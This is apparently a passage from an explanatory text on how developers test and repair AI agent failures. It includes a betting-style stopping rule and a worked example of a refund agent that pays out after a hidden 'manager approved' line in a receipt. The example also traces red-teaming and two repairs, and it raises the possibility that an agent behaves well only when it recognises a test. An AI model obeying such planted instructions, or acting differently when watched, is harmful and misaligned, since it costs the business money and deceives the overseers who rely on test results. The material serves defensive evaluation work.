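In a simple version, an imaginary gambler starts with £1 and bets that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session is below 10 per cent. The gambler's money grows by 5 per cent after each session without a new kind and shrinks by 45 per cent after each session with one. If the chance is 10 per cent, the game is fair, because 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1, and the gambler has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. So if the gambler reaches £20, the developer can stop with 95 per cent confidence that the chance is below 10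 per cent. This would take 62 sessions in a row without a new kind of failure. The full method combines many sizes of bet and many starting times.

Li, Hays and colleagues tested the method on about 5,000 recorded sessions of coding agents, in which they had identified 538 kinds of failure. They needed 3,045 sessions on average to show that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10 per cent. They suggest counting a failure as new if the existing fixes would not prevent it, which suits a developer who is judging a repair. But the method counts trivial and disastrous new failures equally, so it cannot put an upper bound on the expected harm.

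### A worked example

A hypothetical online shop uses an AI agent to read customers' messages and issue refunds. In a test, the agent pays a refund because an attached receipt contains a hidden statement that a manager has approved it. Before starting a repair, the developer sets three conditions for release. The agent must obey planted instructions in fewer than 1 per cent of ordinary messages, refuse no more than 2 per cent of genuine refund requests, and never pay more than £50 to an outside team that attacks it.

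Two red teams find 40 and 30 kinds of successful attack, with 12 in common. Together they have found 58 of an estimated 100 kinds, so at least 42 probably remain. The developer therefore also runs an automated attacker based on a different model. Of its first 200 successes, 10 are the only example of their kind, so its next success has only about a 5 per cent chance of being a kind it hasn't already found. More searching with this attacker would add little, so the developer turns to the repair.

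There are now 70 known kinds. The developer uses 50 for the repair and seals the other 20 in two sets of ten, so that two repairs can each be tested on an unused set.

The first repair trains the agent to refuse the known attacks. For the second, engineers study the failures and conclude that the agent treats text in attachments as if the shop's staff had written it. They go back to the model from before the first repair and train it on varied examples of whose instructions to follow, along with many genuine refund requests.

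| Check | Before repair | After first repair | After second repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resists the original receipt | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| Resists close variants | 14% | 97% | 99% |
| Resists a sealed set of ten kinds | 12% | 44% | 94% |
| Resists the same trick in delivery notes and invoices | 10% | 15% | 91% |
| Attempts by a new outside team that succeed | 31% | 18% | 0.6% |
| Genuine refund requests refused | 1% | 9% | 1% |

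After the first repair, the agent resists the tricks it trained on, but it still falls for the same trick in other documents and turns away many more honest customers than before. The developer decides to repair it again.

After the second repair, the fix looks general. The developer then plants instructions in randomly chosen messages from real customers, which give the agent fewer clues that it is being tested. The agent handles the first 60 correctly, but this shows only that its failure rate is probably below 5 per cent. After 300 messages without a failure, that limit falls to 1 per cent. The outside team succeeds in 12 of 2,000 attempts and never gets more than £20.

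The agent meets all three conditions, and the developer accepts it. Because an attacker could repeat any of the 12 successful attacks, the shop also requires a person to approve a second refund to the same customer.

If the outside team had obtained a large refund with another hidden line in a receipt, the developer would have had good reason to reject the model and return to an earlier stage of training, because two repairs would have failed to remove the same fault. If the agent had passed every test but then paid fraudulent refunds in real use, the developer should have stopped relying on the 300 clean trials, because the agent may have recognised that it was being tested.

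The developer can add the 12 successful attacks to the next version's training data. Both sealed sets have now been used as tests, so judging that version will require new held-out failures.
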